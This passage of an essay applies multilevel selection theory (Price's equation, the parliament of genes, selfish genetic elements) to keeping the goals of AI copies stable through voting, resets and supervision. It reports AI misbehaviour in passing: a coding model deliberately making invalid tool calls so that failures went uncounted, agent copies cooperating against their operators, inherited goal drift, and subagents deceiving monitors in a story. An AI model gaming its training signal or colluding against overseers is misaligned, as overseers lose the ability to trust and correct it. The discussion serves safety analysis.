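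Exact copying would also remove much of the variation that selection acts on. Biological diseases evolve because copying errors keep producing new variants, and Finnveden and colleagues argue that error correction could nearly eliminate such errors. The electricity company's script, by contrast, was written to make random changes. When copying is exact, the remaining variation comes mostly from the copies' different experiences.

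Those experiences are harder to control, because a system that works in the world has to keep learning about it. Suppose the company rebuilt its forecaster along the lines *AGI and Lock-in* proposes. It would save one AI with a thorough understanding of what the forecast is for. Whenever a new kind of question came up, such as whether the forecast should include a ship that draws power from the harbour, the company would start a fresh copy of that AI and ask it. The workers wouldn't have to interpret the company's goal themselves. They would only have to intend to follow this central interpreter, and ask it when unsure.

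Finnveden and colleagues prefer this arrangement for complex goals partly because it is easier to check. A supervisor can compare a worker's predictions of the interpreter's answers with the actual answers, and separately test whether the worker acts on those answers. If every worker kept its own version of the goal, small differences might grow into conflict. Because a single interpreter is a single point of failure, they suggest having several and settling disagreements among them before any worker acts on the result.

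The company would often reset workers on short tasks to a tested state. It couldn't reset a worker on a long task that often, so copies that had learned less would supervise it. For example, an AI might research a subject for months while copies that had spent far less time on it approved each new design. The company would also test workers in simulated emergencies and, if its tools were good enough, check their internal computations for signs of a changed goal.

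### How much a majority vote can correct

Voting can remove most random errors. Suppose three copies make the same decision, and each errs 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The vote is wrong only if at least two of them err. There are three possible pairs, so the chance that exactly two copies err is 3 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99. The chance that all three err is one in a million. The vote is therefore wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, or once in about 3,400 decisions. Five copies would reduce the figure to about 0.001 per cent.

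If all three copies drift for the same reason, they err together, and the vote is wrong 1 per cent of the time, as often as a single copy. In practice some errors would have a common cause and others wouldn't. If one error in ten affects all the copies at once, a vote among three copies is wrong about 0.12 per cent of the time, and even with a million copies the rate can't fall below 0.1 per cent.

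Voting also requires repairs. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance every month of a lasting change in its goal. If nobody repairs the copies, after 69 months each is as likely as not to have drifted, and so is the majority. If the company replaces any outvoted copy at the end of each month, the majority fails only when two copies drift in the same month, which has about a 2 per cent chance of happening over the same 69 months.

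Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on exam questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had made them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent and the best single model 90.5 per cent, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

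*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for this loss. If the errors of any two voters have correlation ρ, then *N* voters are equivalent to about *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and adding more barely helps.

These studies measured wrong answers rather than changed goals, and they mostly compared different models. Copies of one model start out identical, so their errors should overlap at least as much. Finnveden and colleagues recommend voting only as a defence against drift that is effectively random. For systematic drift, their argument relies on resets, tests and supervision.

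### Changes that come from correct learning

Error correction ensures that a computer stores and processes data as its program specifies. It does not stop a goal from changing when the computer processes new data correctly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a small case at the software company Cursor, which retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions as often as every five hours. The training process originally discarded examples in which the model had made an invalid call to a tool, such as a program that reads files. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because those failures then didn't count against it. No data had been corrupted, so error correction would have preserved the habit. Cursor fixed the problem by counting the invalid calls as failures.

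Cursor knew what it wanted from Composer, so it could recognise the habit as a fault. Faults are harder to recognise when a system learns something relevant to the goal itself. *Value drift threat models* suggests that an AI might notice its values changing and see the change as moral progress, much as people now see their societies' turn against slavery.

Finnveden and colleagues would let earlier versions of the AI judge later ones. A saved copy could read a summary of its successor's reasoning and object if the successor had broken a rule that the copy never wanted broken. The institution could also give the same arguments to several fresh copies in different orders. If the order changed their conclusions, something other than the merits of the arguments would have influenced them.

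A good decision can sound terrible to someone who knows only some of the reasons for it, so the older copy must have strong grounds before it objects, and it will let some real drift pass. An institution that feared drift enough could keep its AIs away from any idea that caused trouble, or stop philosophical inquiry. Its goal would then stay the same, but nobody would find out if the goal was a mistake.

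### Supervisors that drift and resets that fail

Supervisors might change too, especially if they read the same material as the AIs they supervise. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a few unaffected testers would be enough to raise the alarm, and the institution could then reset both the tested system and the testers. A supervisor could also watch only selected parts of another AI's computation, chosen to reveal a change of goal but not the argument behind it.

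This works if at least some supervisors see the problem. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Copies may also cooperate against the people who run them, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. An unaffected supervisor also needs the power to act on what it notices, just as a selfish gene stays in check only if other genes can suppress it.

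Resets can also fail, because a fresh copy may adopt drift from the record it is given to continue. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found this in a stock-trading simulation, reported in *Inherited Goal Drift*. They told AI agents to maximise profit while messages in the simulation pressed them to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, only the oldest model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted from its instructions to any real extent. The researchers then had the other models continue a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal on their own, adopted the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximising profit.

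All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how often current ones would fail. But the mechanism matters for any system that relies on resets. A fresh copy that takes over a long task can't continue the work without reading its predecessor's notes, and the drift can return through those notes.

### What resets cost

The economist Robin Hanson made a broader version of this objection in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), a reply to Shulman. Copies that do different jobs adapt differently, and what they learn may be hard to merge into one mind. A single saved copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist, so a system that keeps returning to that copy would innovate less. *What fully automated firms will look like*, by contrast, predicts that a firm of AI copies will preserve and share everything that millions of them have learned.

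As a compromise, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that the institution could search for the smallest change to a trusted AI that gives it a needed skill, test the changed version thoroughly, and save it as a new starting point. This keeps the skill without all the months of experience that produced it. But it would be slow, and it assumes that designers can add a skill without disturbing the goal. Hanson doubted that this is possible in general, because a large mind's values may not be separable from the rest of it. Finnveden and colleagues take that risk seriously too, which is why they propose so many checks.

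Hanson also thought history was evidence against very large unions. Values are more uniform within one brain than within a species, and within a firm than within a nation, even though larger groups would gain a lot from agreeing. Shulman could answer that no species or nation has been able to copy its members exactly and test the copies before use. But Hanson pointed out that shared values aren't the only way to coordinate. Emulations could respect property, trade, and agree before their creation to stop running when they can no longer pay for their computing. On this view, copies with somewhat different goals could still work together, as people do.

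Richard Ngo's short story "One" depicts what might go wrong when a system merges its copies' experience. Its narrator is an AI with a billion subagents that repeatedly trains single subagents to do what several had done together. For a time, subagents with eventful histories count for more in this training, and the system gradually becomes more risk-seeking although no subagent wants that. Interviewing the subagents about their goals might miss such a shift, but comparing the system with a saved earlier version could reveal it. Occasionally a subagent also gains influence by deceiving the others. The narrator claims to have caught every one before long, but it would not know about any it had missed.

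### How distance changes the problem

Central correction takes time because it depends on messages crossing the system. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measured this delay relative to processing speed by dividing the time a signal needs to cross a system by the time the system needs for one processing step. This ratio is about 1 for a human brain. Sandberg estimated that a humanlike mind running at normal speed could span at most 30,000 kilometres before delays slowed it down. Larger minds would have to work in layers, in which fast local units do most of the processing and slower upper levels intervene when needed.

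A system can be too spread out for its parts to think in step but still compact enough for them to keep the same goals. Whether they do depends on how the message delay compares with the time a component needs to learn something that changes its goal. Nobody knows that time for future systems, but Cursor's five hours shows how quickly a company can already retrain a model in use. The table compares this figure with delays from three sources. *Design and Empirical Evaluation of a Network-Centric, On-Premises Architecture for Earth Observation* (2026) measured delays between machines at one site, *Aurora DSQL* (2026) measured them between data centres in Virginia and Oregon, and Vera (2025), in *From Space to Street*, gives the figures for missions to Mars. The last row uses the distance to the nearest star, about 4.2 light-years.

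| Separation | Time for a message and its reply | Compared with retraining every five hours |
|---|---|---|
| Machines at one site | about 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds | about 300 million exchanges per retraining |
| Virginia and Oregon | about 62 milliseconds | about 290,000 exchanges per retraining |
| Earth and Mars | up to 40 minutes | at least 7 exchanges per retraining |
| Earth and Mars during a blackout | up to two weeks without contact | up to 67 retrainings without contact |
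| The Sun and the nearest star | about 8.5 years | about 15,000 retrainings per exchange |

Central correction comes too late if a component can do lasting damage, spread its change to others or disable the correction mechanism before the centre notices the problem and its response arrives. On Earth, signals travel so fast that nearly all the delay comes from noticing the problem. For instance, Cursor's model Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking users questions instead, and Cursor could respond only after it saw the rate of edits falling.

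Mars is a borderline case. A centre on Earth could examine each retrained model before the next one was due during normal contact, but not during a blackout. Suppose a Martian station retrains its own workers every five hours, and one in a thousand has a habit that lets its lineage grow 10 per cent faster than the rest at each retraining. After two weeks without contact, more than a third of the workers would have the habit. The station would need its own supervisors, with the authority to reset workers without approval from Earth.

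Settlements around different stars would each have to correct themselves. Finnveden and colleagues think they could still keep one goal, because each expedition could take a perfect copy of the goal and the means to maintain it. Settlements that later met could resolve their differences by a procedure fixed before departure. But each settlement would have its own interpreter of the goal, and two interpreters that started out identical might answer new questions differently after thousands of years of separate experience. They would be too far apart to consult each other in time. Shulman (2010) likewise suggests that emulations would have to establish a single coordinating authority before they dispersed through space.

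A settlement could also slow its components' learning so that they changed little during a round trip to the centre. With each exchange taking 8.5 years, they could change significantly only once in several decades, and a settlement that learned so slowly might not cope with surprises on its own planet.

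## The mathematics of selection between parts and between wholes

Exact copying helps keep a system united because it leaves no variants for selection to act on. Most systems with many parts contain variants, so selection can act on two levels at once, as parts compete within each whole and wholes compete with each other. A behaviour that helps a part compete with its neighbours may make the whole less competitive, so whether the behaviour spreads depends on which effect is larger. Biologists have had an exact way to compare the two effects since the early 1970s.

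### What selection needs

Selection requires that units vary, that copies resemble their originals, and that the variation affects how many copies a unit leaves. Biologists call these three conditions Lewontin's recipe, after the geneticist Richard Lewontin. The electricity company's workers meet all three under the nightly script.

Selection stops if any of these is missing. If all the workers were identical, it wouldn't matter which ones the script copied. If copies didn't inherit settings, workers that withheld their readings would still leave more copies, but those copies would be no more likely than other workers to withhold theirs. If the script picked workers at random, withholding could become common only by chance.

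Gardner points out in *Price's equation made clear* (2020) that selection doesn't require competition for resources. It happens even when every lineage grows exponentially, as long as some grow faster than others. Giving the workers a larger computing budget therefore wouldn't end selection among them.

### Separating the two levels

George Price, a former chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published the equation that bears his name in 1970 and soon extended it to groups. Frank (2018), in *The Price Equation Program*, gives the version for two levels:

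Δp̄ = Cov(*w*, *p*) + E(*w*Δ*p*)

Suppose that some programs cooperate, others are selfish, and all of them live in clusters. Each cluster is a whole and each program is a part. The symbols then have these meanings:

- *p* is the share of cooperators in one cluster. p̄ is their share among all the programs, and Δp̄ is the change in that share over one round of copying.
- *w* is a cluster's relative growth, meaning the copies its programs leave on average, divided by the average for all programs everywhere.
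- Cov(*w*, *p*) is the covariance of growth and cooperation. To find it, take how far each cluster is from the average in *w* and in *p*, multiply the two, and average the products over the clusters. It is positive if clusters with more cooperators grow faster.
- Δ*p* is the change in the cooperators' share inside one cluster.
- E stands for an average over clusters. E(*w*Δ*p*) is therefore the average change inside clusters, with fast-growing clusters counting for more.

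In an invented example, clusters A and B have 100 programs each. Cooperators do work that benefits every program in their cluster, so each program leaves one copy plus the cluster's share of cooperators. Selfish programs skip the work and leave 10 per cent more copies than that. (The fractions below are averages.)

| | Cluster A | Cluster B | Both clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators before copying | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
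| Copies per cooperator | 1.8 | 1.2 | |
| Copies per selfish program | 1.98 | 1.32 | |
| Cooperators after copying | 144 of 183.6 (78.4%) | 24 of 129.6 (18.5%) | 168 of 313.2 (53.6%) |

The cooperators' share falls in both clusters but rises overall, because most cooperators are in cluster A, which grows much faster. Price's equation separates the contributions of the two levels. The average program leaves 1.566 copies, and the average program in A leaves 1.836, so A's relative growth is 1.172. B's is 0.828. A's relative growth is therefore 0.172 above average and its share of cooperators is 0.3 above average, while B is below average by the same amounts. The covariance between relative growth and the share of cooperators is 0.172 × 0.3, or about 5.2 percentage points. Within the clusters, the cooperators' share falls by about 1.5 points on average, which leaves an overall gain of 3.6 points.

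Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats* describes the same pattern in a model of microbes, where a strain's share falls within every group during growth but rises once the groups are pooled. The selfish advantage can be much larger than 10 per cent. Shou (2015), in *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms*, works through a case in which cheats produce two offspring for every one that a cooperator produces unaided. With one cooperator in one group of six and five in another group of six, cooperators still rise from 50 to 54 per cent overall.

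If the same programs are regrouped so that both clusters start with 50 cooperators and 50 selfish programs, and the copying rule stays the same, the clusters grow at the same rate. The covariance is then zero and only the loss inside clusters remains, so the cooperators' share falls from 50 per cent to 47.6 per cent (75 of 157.5).

Price's equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for any population but can't predict what a particular one will do. Some critics have compared it to a footballer who explains that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner answers that a child learning the game needs to know this. The electricity company can't use the equation to predict whether withholding will spread, but the equation does show that the company should measure how the habit's frequency changes within each group of workers and whether groups with less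 of it do better.

### Why wholes have to differ

Price showed that the covariance equals the variance in the trait multiplied by the slope of the line that best predicts growth from the trait. If every cluster has the same share of cooperators, selection between clusters can't favour them, however much cooperation helps a cluster to grow. In the example, two clusters that average 50 per cent cooperators must be at least as different as 69 and 31 per cent to keep the overall share of cooperators from falling.

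The clusters also have to stay different. If A and B keep growing separately under the same rule, cooperators reach about 63 per cent of all programs after six rounds. By then nearly all the programs are in A, where the selfish share is growing. Cooperators fall below half in the fifteenth round and keep declining.

New variation can come from a population bottleneck, in which a few individuals found each new group. Suppose we pool all the programs when half of them are cooperators, start each new cluster from a few programs drawn at random, and let it grow to full size before the copying rule applies. With seven founders per cluster, the cooperators' share of the population stays the same. With more than seven, the clusters are too alike and the share falls. With one founder, every cluster is made up entirely of cooperators or entirely of selfish programs. Each cooperator then leaves 2 copies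 and each selfish program leaves 1.1, so the cooperators' share rises from 50 to 64.5 per cent in one round.

With only one cluster, the covariance is zero and relative growth is 1, so Price's equation reduces to the change inside that cluster, which always favours selfish programs. Even if 99 per cent of the programs cooperate at the start, selfish programs make up half after only about 48 rounds. As they take over, the number of copies per program falls from almost 2 towards 1.1. The selfish programs end up copying more slowly than the cooperators did at the start, but in every round they still copy faster than the cooperators around them.

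A single intelligence with no rivals is in this position. Biologists have argued over a similar case in James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, the idea that life helps keep the Earth habitable. The Earth has no population of competing biospheres. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* concludes that without such a population, a biosphere can change over time but can't acquire adaptations by natural selection, even through repeated resets. Doolittle (2025), in *Darwinizing Gaia*, argues that the hypothesis would make sense if biologists extended Lewontin's recipe to count lasting longer as well as reproducing. That extension may help explain why some ecosystems are still here, but it offers little protection to a single intelligence, because there is no better one to replace it if it fails.

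People can supply the missing comparison. The electricity company could run twenty forecasters side by side and copy the best ones in full, which would make the covariance matter again. If it can run only one, it can compare that forecaster with a saved earlier version, but it then needs its own measure of which is better. A system that nobody can compare or replace has to rely on its own parts to limit selfish habits.

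### Relatedness and starting from one cell

Biologists often describe the same effects with a number called relatedness, written *r*, which measures how much better than chance one individual's trait predicts the traits of those it interacts with. In clusters A and B, the average cooperator lives in a cluster with 68 per cent cooperators, and the average selfish program lives in one with 32 per cent. Relatedness is the difference between these two figures, 0.36. It is zero when the clusters are evenly mixed and 1 when each cluster grows from a single founder. The break-even point of seven founders corresponds to a relatedness of one seventh.

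Relatedness is the *r* in Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton devised to explain altruism. Selection favours helping if *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the recipient's reproduction and *c* is the cost to the helper's. Gardner shows that Hamilton's rule and the split between levels describe the same process in two ways, though biologists argued for decades over which was correct.

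If *r* is 1, selection favours help whenever its benefit exceeds the helper's loss, regardless of which member reproduces. This is why most cells in an animal's body can give up having descendants of their own. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, defines conflict as a difference between the outcomes that would be best for different members' genes, so a group of identical cells starts without any. Bourke also distinguishes potential from actual conflict. For example, worker bees whose mother mated with several males would gain by favouring full sisters over half-sisters when raising new queens, but they can't tell them apart well enough to do so.

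Mutations disturb this harmony. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022) explain in *Multicellularity in animals* that the relevant relatedness is at the gene that controls the trait. A new mutation is absent from all the other cells, so relatedness at that gene is zero, even if every other gene is identical. The same would apply to a thousand copies of one AI model if one of them acquired a new habit that its own copies would inherit. Selection could still favour the habit, even if the models were alike in every other respect.

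Starting each new whole from one cell limits the damage selfish mutants can do. A selfish mutant can do well in a body full of cooperative cells, but if it founds the next body, all the cells there are selfish. With no cooperative cells to exploit, that body competes badly against cooperative ones. A whole that starts from a large piece of its parent, as when a *Hydra* buds, can inherit a mixture of selfish and cooperative cells, so the selfish lineage can persist for generations.

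In *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) used the fungus *Neurospora crassa* to test how relatedness affects cooperation. They grew eight cultures of an ordinary strain, in which neighbouring colonies fuse and share their cell nuclei, and eight of a mutant strain that can't fuse. After 31 transfers to fresh growth medium, spore output had fallen in all eight fusing cultures, by a factor of three on average, but had not changed significantly in the others. The fusing cultures contained cheats that invested little in the shared body. Most of these produced fewer spores than the original strain when grown alone but outcompeted it when the two were mixed.

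Every colony in both treatments began as a single-celled spore, so a single-celled start wasn't enough when colonies merged soon afterwards. Software wholes could lose the benefit of a single founder in the same way. If the company started each forecaster from one tested worker but let forecasters exchange workers freely, a selfish worker from one forecaster could exploit the cooperators in another.

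Cheats didn't always take over in the fungus cultures. In one culture they had an advantage only while they were rare, and all but one of the fusing cultures still contained cooperative types after 41 transfers. When Bastiaans and colleagues tested three cheats against a strain the cheats couldn't fuse with, the cheats lost their advantage but still did better than expected from their poor growth alone. They may have fed on substances that leaked from their neighbours.

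It is less clear how much a single-cell start matters over long periods. Asexual strains of one flatworm have reproduced only by splitting for decades in laboratories and seem to function as well as sexual strains. Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024), in *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, compared 129 lineages of plants, animals, fungi and algae. Those that always start from one cell had neither more cells nor more types of cell than the rest. Lineages that set their reproductive cells aside early in development did have more cell types, mostly because of a pattern among animals. Early separation keeps later mutations in the body out of the next generation, but it may also help by making development more flexible, and the comparison can't show which effect matters.

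Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, argues that a group can look designed for its own success only if something ends nearly all selection within it. Either the members must be identical, or something must repress competition among members that differ, as some insect workers do when they destroy one another's eggs.

### When the majority suppresses a minority

The biologist Egbert Leigh argued in 1971 that genes repress competition among themselves, and called this the "parliament of genes". A gene that spreads at the organism's expense harms most of the other genes, because they depend on the same body to reproduce. These genes far outnumber it, so a mutation that stops it is more likely to arise among them. Scott and West (2019) turned this argument into a mathematical model in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*.

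Their model concerns genes they call trait distorters. A distorter changes some trait of the organism, such as the proportion of daughters among its offspring, in a way that gets the gene into more offspring but leaves the organism with fewer. Normally, an organism with one copy of a gene variant passes it to half of its offspring. For a distorter, the share is (1 + *t*)/2, where *t* is the transmission bias. The distortion also reduces the organism's number of offspring by a fraction *c*. Both *t* and *c* increase with the strength of the distortion, *k*.

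A rare distorter spreads if *c* < *t*(1 − *c*). The left side is what it loses because the organism has fewer offspring, and the right side is what it gains by reaching more of those that remain. If nothing suppresses it, it spreads until every organism carries it.

A suppressor is a variant of a gene elsewhere in the genome that switches the distorter off. It reduces the organism's offspring by a fixed share, and in the main model it acts only when the distorter is present. In an organism that carries the distorter, the suppressor replaces the loss of *c* with the loss from suppression. The suppressor therefore spreads once the distorter is common if the loss from suppression is less than *c*.

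For one illustration, Scott and West set the suppression cost at 0.15, the transmission bias at 0.87*k* and the cost of distortion at 0.9*k*^1.5. Three strengths lead to three different outcomes:

| Strength *k* | Transmission bias *t* | Cost *c* | Gain *t*(1 − *c*) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.174 | 0.080 | 0.160 | spreads, and suppression doesn't pay |
| 0.4 | 0.348 | 0.228 | 0.269 | spreads, but then a suppressor spreads too |
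| 0.5 | 0.435 | 0.318 | 0.297 | never spreads |

Suppression becomes beneficial once the distorter's strength, *k*, exceeds about 0.30, the point where 0.9*k*^1.5 equals 0.15. Above about 0.47, a distorter harms the organism so much that it can't spread even without a suppressor.

The weak distorter stays for good, and every organism ends up with 8 per cent fewer offspring. With a distorter just below the threshold strength, the loss would approach 15 per cent. In general, a lasting distorter in the model can reduce an organism's offspring by as much as suppression would, but no more. Scott and West expect suppression to do little harm in nature, because cells can often destroy a gene's messages before making any protein from them. If suppression reduced offspring by only 1 per cent, the threshold strength would fall to about 0.05.

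Suppressors also spread faster against stronger distorters. When every organism carries the distorter and the suppressor is still rare, the suppressor's frequency grows by a factor of (1 − suppression cost)/(1 − *c*) each generation. For a distorter of strength 0.4, this factor is 0.85/0.772, or growth of about 10 per cent, and the suppressor becomes ten times as common in about 24 generations. For a strength of 0.32, just above the threshold, growth is about 1.5 per cent and the same increase takes about 150 generations. A larger transmission bias helps a distorter last longer, but the higher cost to the organism usually outweighs this.

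Once the suppressor is common, the distorter no longer gains from its bias, and organisms without the distorter avoid the loss of fitness that suppression causes, so the distorter dies out. If the suppressor is always active, however, it reduces fitness equally whether or not the distorter is present. The distorter is then harmless and can remain in the population unexpressed. Similarly, a company that permanently filtered out a habit in its workers might preserve the habit without noticing, and discover it only after switching the filter off.

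### Distorters that grow stronger, and cabals

Scott and West also let the distorter's strength evolve. A stronger version replaces a weaker one as long as the extra transmission outweighs the extra loss of offspring. Distorters therefore tend to strengthen until they cross the threshold and trigger their own suppression. In a simulation of 2,000 individuals where suppression reduced offspring only slightly, distorters first grew stronger and then disappeared.

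This depends on the numbers, however. With the values in the table, a distorter that strengthened in small steps would stop at about 0.301, just short of the exact threshold of 0.303, so it would escape suppression and every organism would lose almost 15 per cent of its offspring. Scott and West acknowledge this exception, which arises when suppression harms the organism more than the distorter does at the strength that benefits the distorter most. They think it is rare because suppression usually does little harm.

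So far the model has assumed that a suppressor is always available. Scott and West next asked what happens if distorters and suppressors both have to arise by chance. They call the genes that would gain from a particular distortion a "cabal", and write θ for the cabal's share of the genome. The average distortion over a long period is then about

*k* × θ*ρ*_D / ((1 − θ)*ρ*_S)

where *ρ*_D is the rate at which each gene in the cabal produces new distorters and *ρ*_S is the rate at which each gene outside it produces suppressors. If the rates are equal, what matters is the size of the cabal relative to the rest. The size of the genome cancels out, because a larger genome produces more distorters and more suppressors in the same proportion.

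Real cabals are a small part of the genome. Scott and West estimate that the genes that would gain from a bias towards sons make up about 0.1 per cent of a fruit fly's genome, and that those that would gain from a bias towards daughters make up about 4 per cent of a woman's. If the cabal is 4 per cent of the genome, the rates are equal and the strength is 0.6, the average distortion is only 0.025.

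Even when the average distortion is low, though, periods of harm can be long. With the genome size and mutation rates from one of Scott and West's calculations, a cabal of 4 per cent would produce a new distorter every 2.5 million generations, and the suppressor would follow about 104,000 generations later. The trait would be undistorted about 96 per cent of the time and fully distorted for the rest. A species may survive such a period, but a single AI system might not if its parts could do irreversible damage.

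The formula assumes that one distorter disappears before the next arrives. Scott and West dropped this assumption in simulations where several distorters could be present at once, averaging 36 runs of 30,000 generations each. When the cabal was a tenth of the genome, the distortion stayed small and genome size made little difference. When the cabal was half the genome, the distortion was larger, and the effect of genome size depended on how the distorters worked. Larger genomes reduced the harm from crude distorters, which interfered with one another and could be weakened by any suppressor, but increased the harm from sophisticated ones, which combined well and each needed its own suppressor.

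The model leaves out selfish genes that spread without distorting a trait. It also covers only one trait at a time, but many weak distorters of different traits could each fall below the threshold and together do serious harm.

### What software would need

For the parliament of genes to work in software, many components must share an interest in stopping a selfish one, and they must outnumber those that gain from it. Copies of one AI model may not meet this condition. If retraining gives most of them the same selfish habit, the selfish copies outnumber the others from the start.

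The majority's interest may also differ from the builder's. Scott and West define the individual's interest as that of the majority of its genes, so in their model the majority never acts against the individual's interest. But the electricity company wants an accurate forecast. If 600 of its 1,000 workers gained from taking computing time away from the program that combines their numbers, suppression by the majority would protect that arrangement even though it made the forecast less accurate.

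Components must also be able to vary in ways that produce suppressors about as quickly as selfish habits appear. A fixed set of monitoring programs can stop only the habits its designers thought of. When *ρ*_S is zero, the first distorter that gets past them stays until someone outside the system intervenes, as Cursor's engineers did when Composer learned to make invalid tool calls. Components also need some power over their neighbours, because noticing a selfish neighbour achieves little if a component can't ignore the neighbour's messages, reduce its influence or report it.

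Workers must also be rewarded for suppression, and the company's script doesn't do this. Suppose a worker starts estimating a withholding neighbour's missing readings from a public weather station. When the script reruns the forecast without the withholder, the result is only slightly worse, so the withholder's score drops. But when the script reruns the forecast without the helpful worker, the withholder is still running and the forecast is just as good. The helpful worker gets no credit for its estimates, and the time taken by making them may even lower its score. The habit of estimating would probably die out.

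Genes avoid this problem because they share a body. A suppressor spreads when organisms that carry it have more offspring than organisms that don't, so Leigh's parliament itself depends on competition between wholes. If the company ran many forecasters and copied the best ones in full, forecasters with the helpful worker would lose less accuracy whenever a withholder crashed. The habit of estimating could then spread if the accuracy it preserved was worth the computing time.

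Components that reason could avoid suppression in a way that genes can't. A distorter gene grows stronger whenever that gives it an advantage in the current generation, even if this takes it past the threshold at which suppression becomes worthwhile. A worker that could plan, and knew what the others would tolerate, could keep its demands just below that threshold. Making suppression easier would still help, because it would lower the threshold.

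## Conflict observed inside genomes, bodies and colonies

Scott and West's model gives the conditions under which a selfish gene spreads and those under which other genes stop it, but only observation can show how often those conditions hold. Biologists have observed selfish parts in wild mice, tumours, wasp nests and dishes of starving amoebae. The outcomes range from almost complete suppression of the selfish part to the death of the whole population.

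### A piece of chromosome that disables rival sperm

A selfish genetic element is a piece of DNA that gets copied more often than normal inheritance would allow, even if this harms the animal. A well-studied example is the *t* haplotype, a long stretch of chromosome 17 in house mice. A male with one *t* copy and one ordinary copy passes the *t* copy to 90 to 100 per cent of his offspring instead of the usual half, according to *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, a 2026 review.

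The mechanism resembles a poison and an antidote. At least four genes on the *t* haplotype are active while the cells that will become sperm still contain both chromosomes, so their products can end up in every sperm. These products disturb an enzyme that affects how the tail beats, and the sperm swim badly. The *t* haplotype also contains an altered version of the gene for that enzyme. The product of this version stays inside the sperm that made it and partly restores swimming there. Sperm without the *t* haplotype lack this product, so their swimming stays impaired.

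This works only if the poison and antidote stay together. The two copies of a chromosome usually exchange pieces, which would soon separate the poison from the antidote, but several segments of the *t* haplotype run in reverse order, which largely prevents exchange. Without exchange, harmful mutations become hard to lose. Kelemen and Vicoso (2017), in *Complex History and Differentiation Patterns of the t-Haplotype, a Mouse Meiotic Driver*, found an excess of protein-changing mutations on the *t* haplotype, especially in regions that had not recently exchanged material with the ordinary chromosome. Mice with two *t* copies die in the womb or are sterile.

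The *t* haplotype is rarer in wild mice than a simple model predicts. If carrier males pass it to 90 per cent of their offspring, carrier females pass it to half, all embryos with two copies die, and nothing else affects its spread, it should spread until two-thirds of adult mice carry it and a fifth of all embryos die. In real populations, carriers make up between zero and about 30 per cent. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* (Manser, Lindholm and colleagues, 2011) followed one wild population for five and a half years and found that the *t* haplotype became rarer, even though female carriers lived longer than other females. Embryo deaths couldn't account for the decline. The explanation it explored is that females often mate with several males. A carrier male has fewer good sperm, so they tend to lose when they compete with another male's.

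*Experiments confirm a dispersive phenotype associated with a natural gene drive system* reports that carriers are also more likely to leave home. This makes sense because sperm competition holds the *t* haplotype back, and it may do better where females have fewer mates. The poison, the antidote, the reversed segments and the travelling all get this stretch of DNA into more mice. By the working definition, the *t* haplotype is therefore a subagent with an independent goal, and it persists at the mouse's expense. It is self-preserving only in the sense that selection has kept these traits because they secure transmission, and it cannot anticipate that two copies in one embryo will destroy both.

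### Copies that fill the genome

Transposable elements, which are DNA sequences that can move to new places in the genome, are simpler and far more numerous. Some cut themselves out and reinsert themselves elsewhere. Others make an RNA copy that the cell turns back into DNA at a new site, so the original stays and the number of copies grows. Ågren and Clark report that transposable elements make up 30 to 80 per cent of the genome in many animals and plants.

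Most insertions do little harm, but some interrupt an important gene, and researchers have linked insertions to haemophilia and cancer. An element that often does this dies with its hosts, so the surviving ones tend to be found where they do no harm. Cells also use small RNA molecules to silence transposable elements. A silenced element can no longer spread, but mutations may take millions of years to erase it. It is then much like the crashed worker that kept its slice of the computing budget. It does nothing that a goal could help predict, and its presence does the host little harm. An active element does spread selfishly, but "makes more copies of itself" fully describes what it does, so calling this a goal adds nothing.

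### Drivers that nothing has suppressed

In the parliament of genes, a harmful driver should eventually meet a suppressor. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, a driver on the X chromosome called *Paris* spread out of south-east Africa over about two decades, and the populations it reached soon had far too many females. Suppressors on other chromosomes followed a few years behind and restored the normal sex ratio. Price, Verspoor and Wedell (2019), in *Ancient gene drives*, contrast this with a related fly, *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, in which a driver has apparently gone unsuppressed for a million years.

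The driver in that species is an X chromosome called SR. Males that carry it destroy their own Y-bearing sperm and father only daughters. About 30 per cent of the X chromosomes in flies near the US-Mexico border are SR. The frequency falls to zero towards Canada, and this pattern has been stable for at least 80 years. Biologists searched for suppressors in the 1940s, 1970s, 1980s and 2010s and found none.

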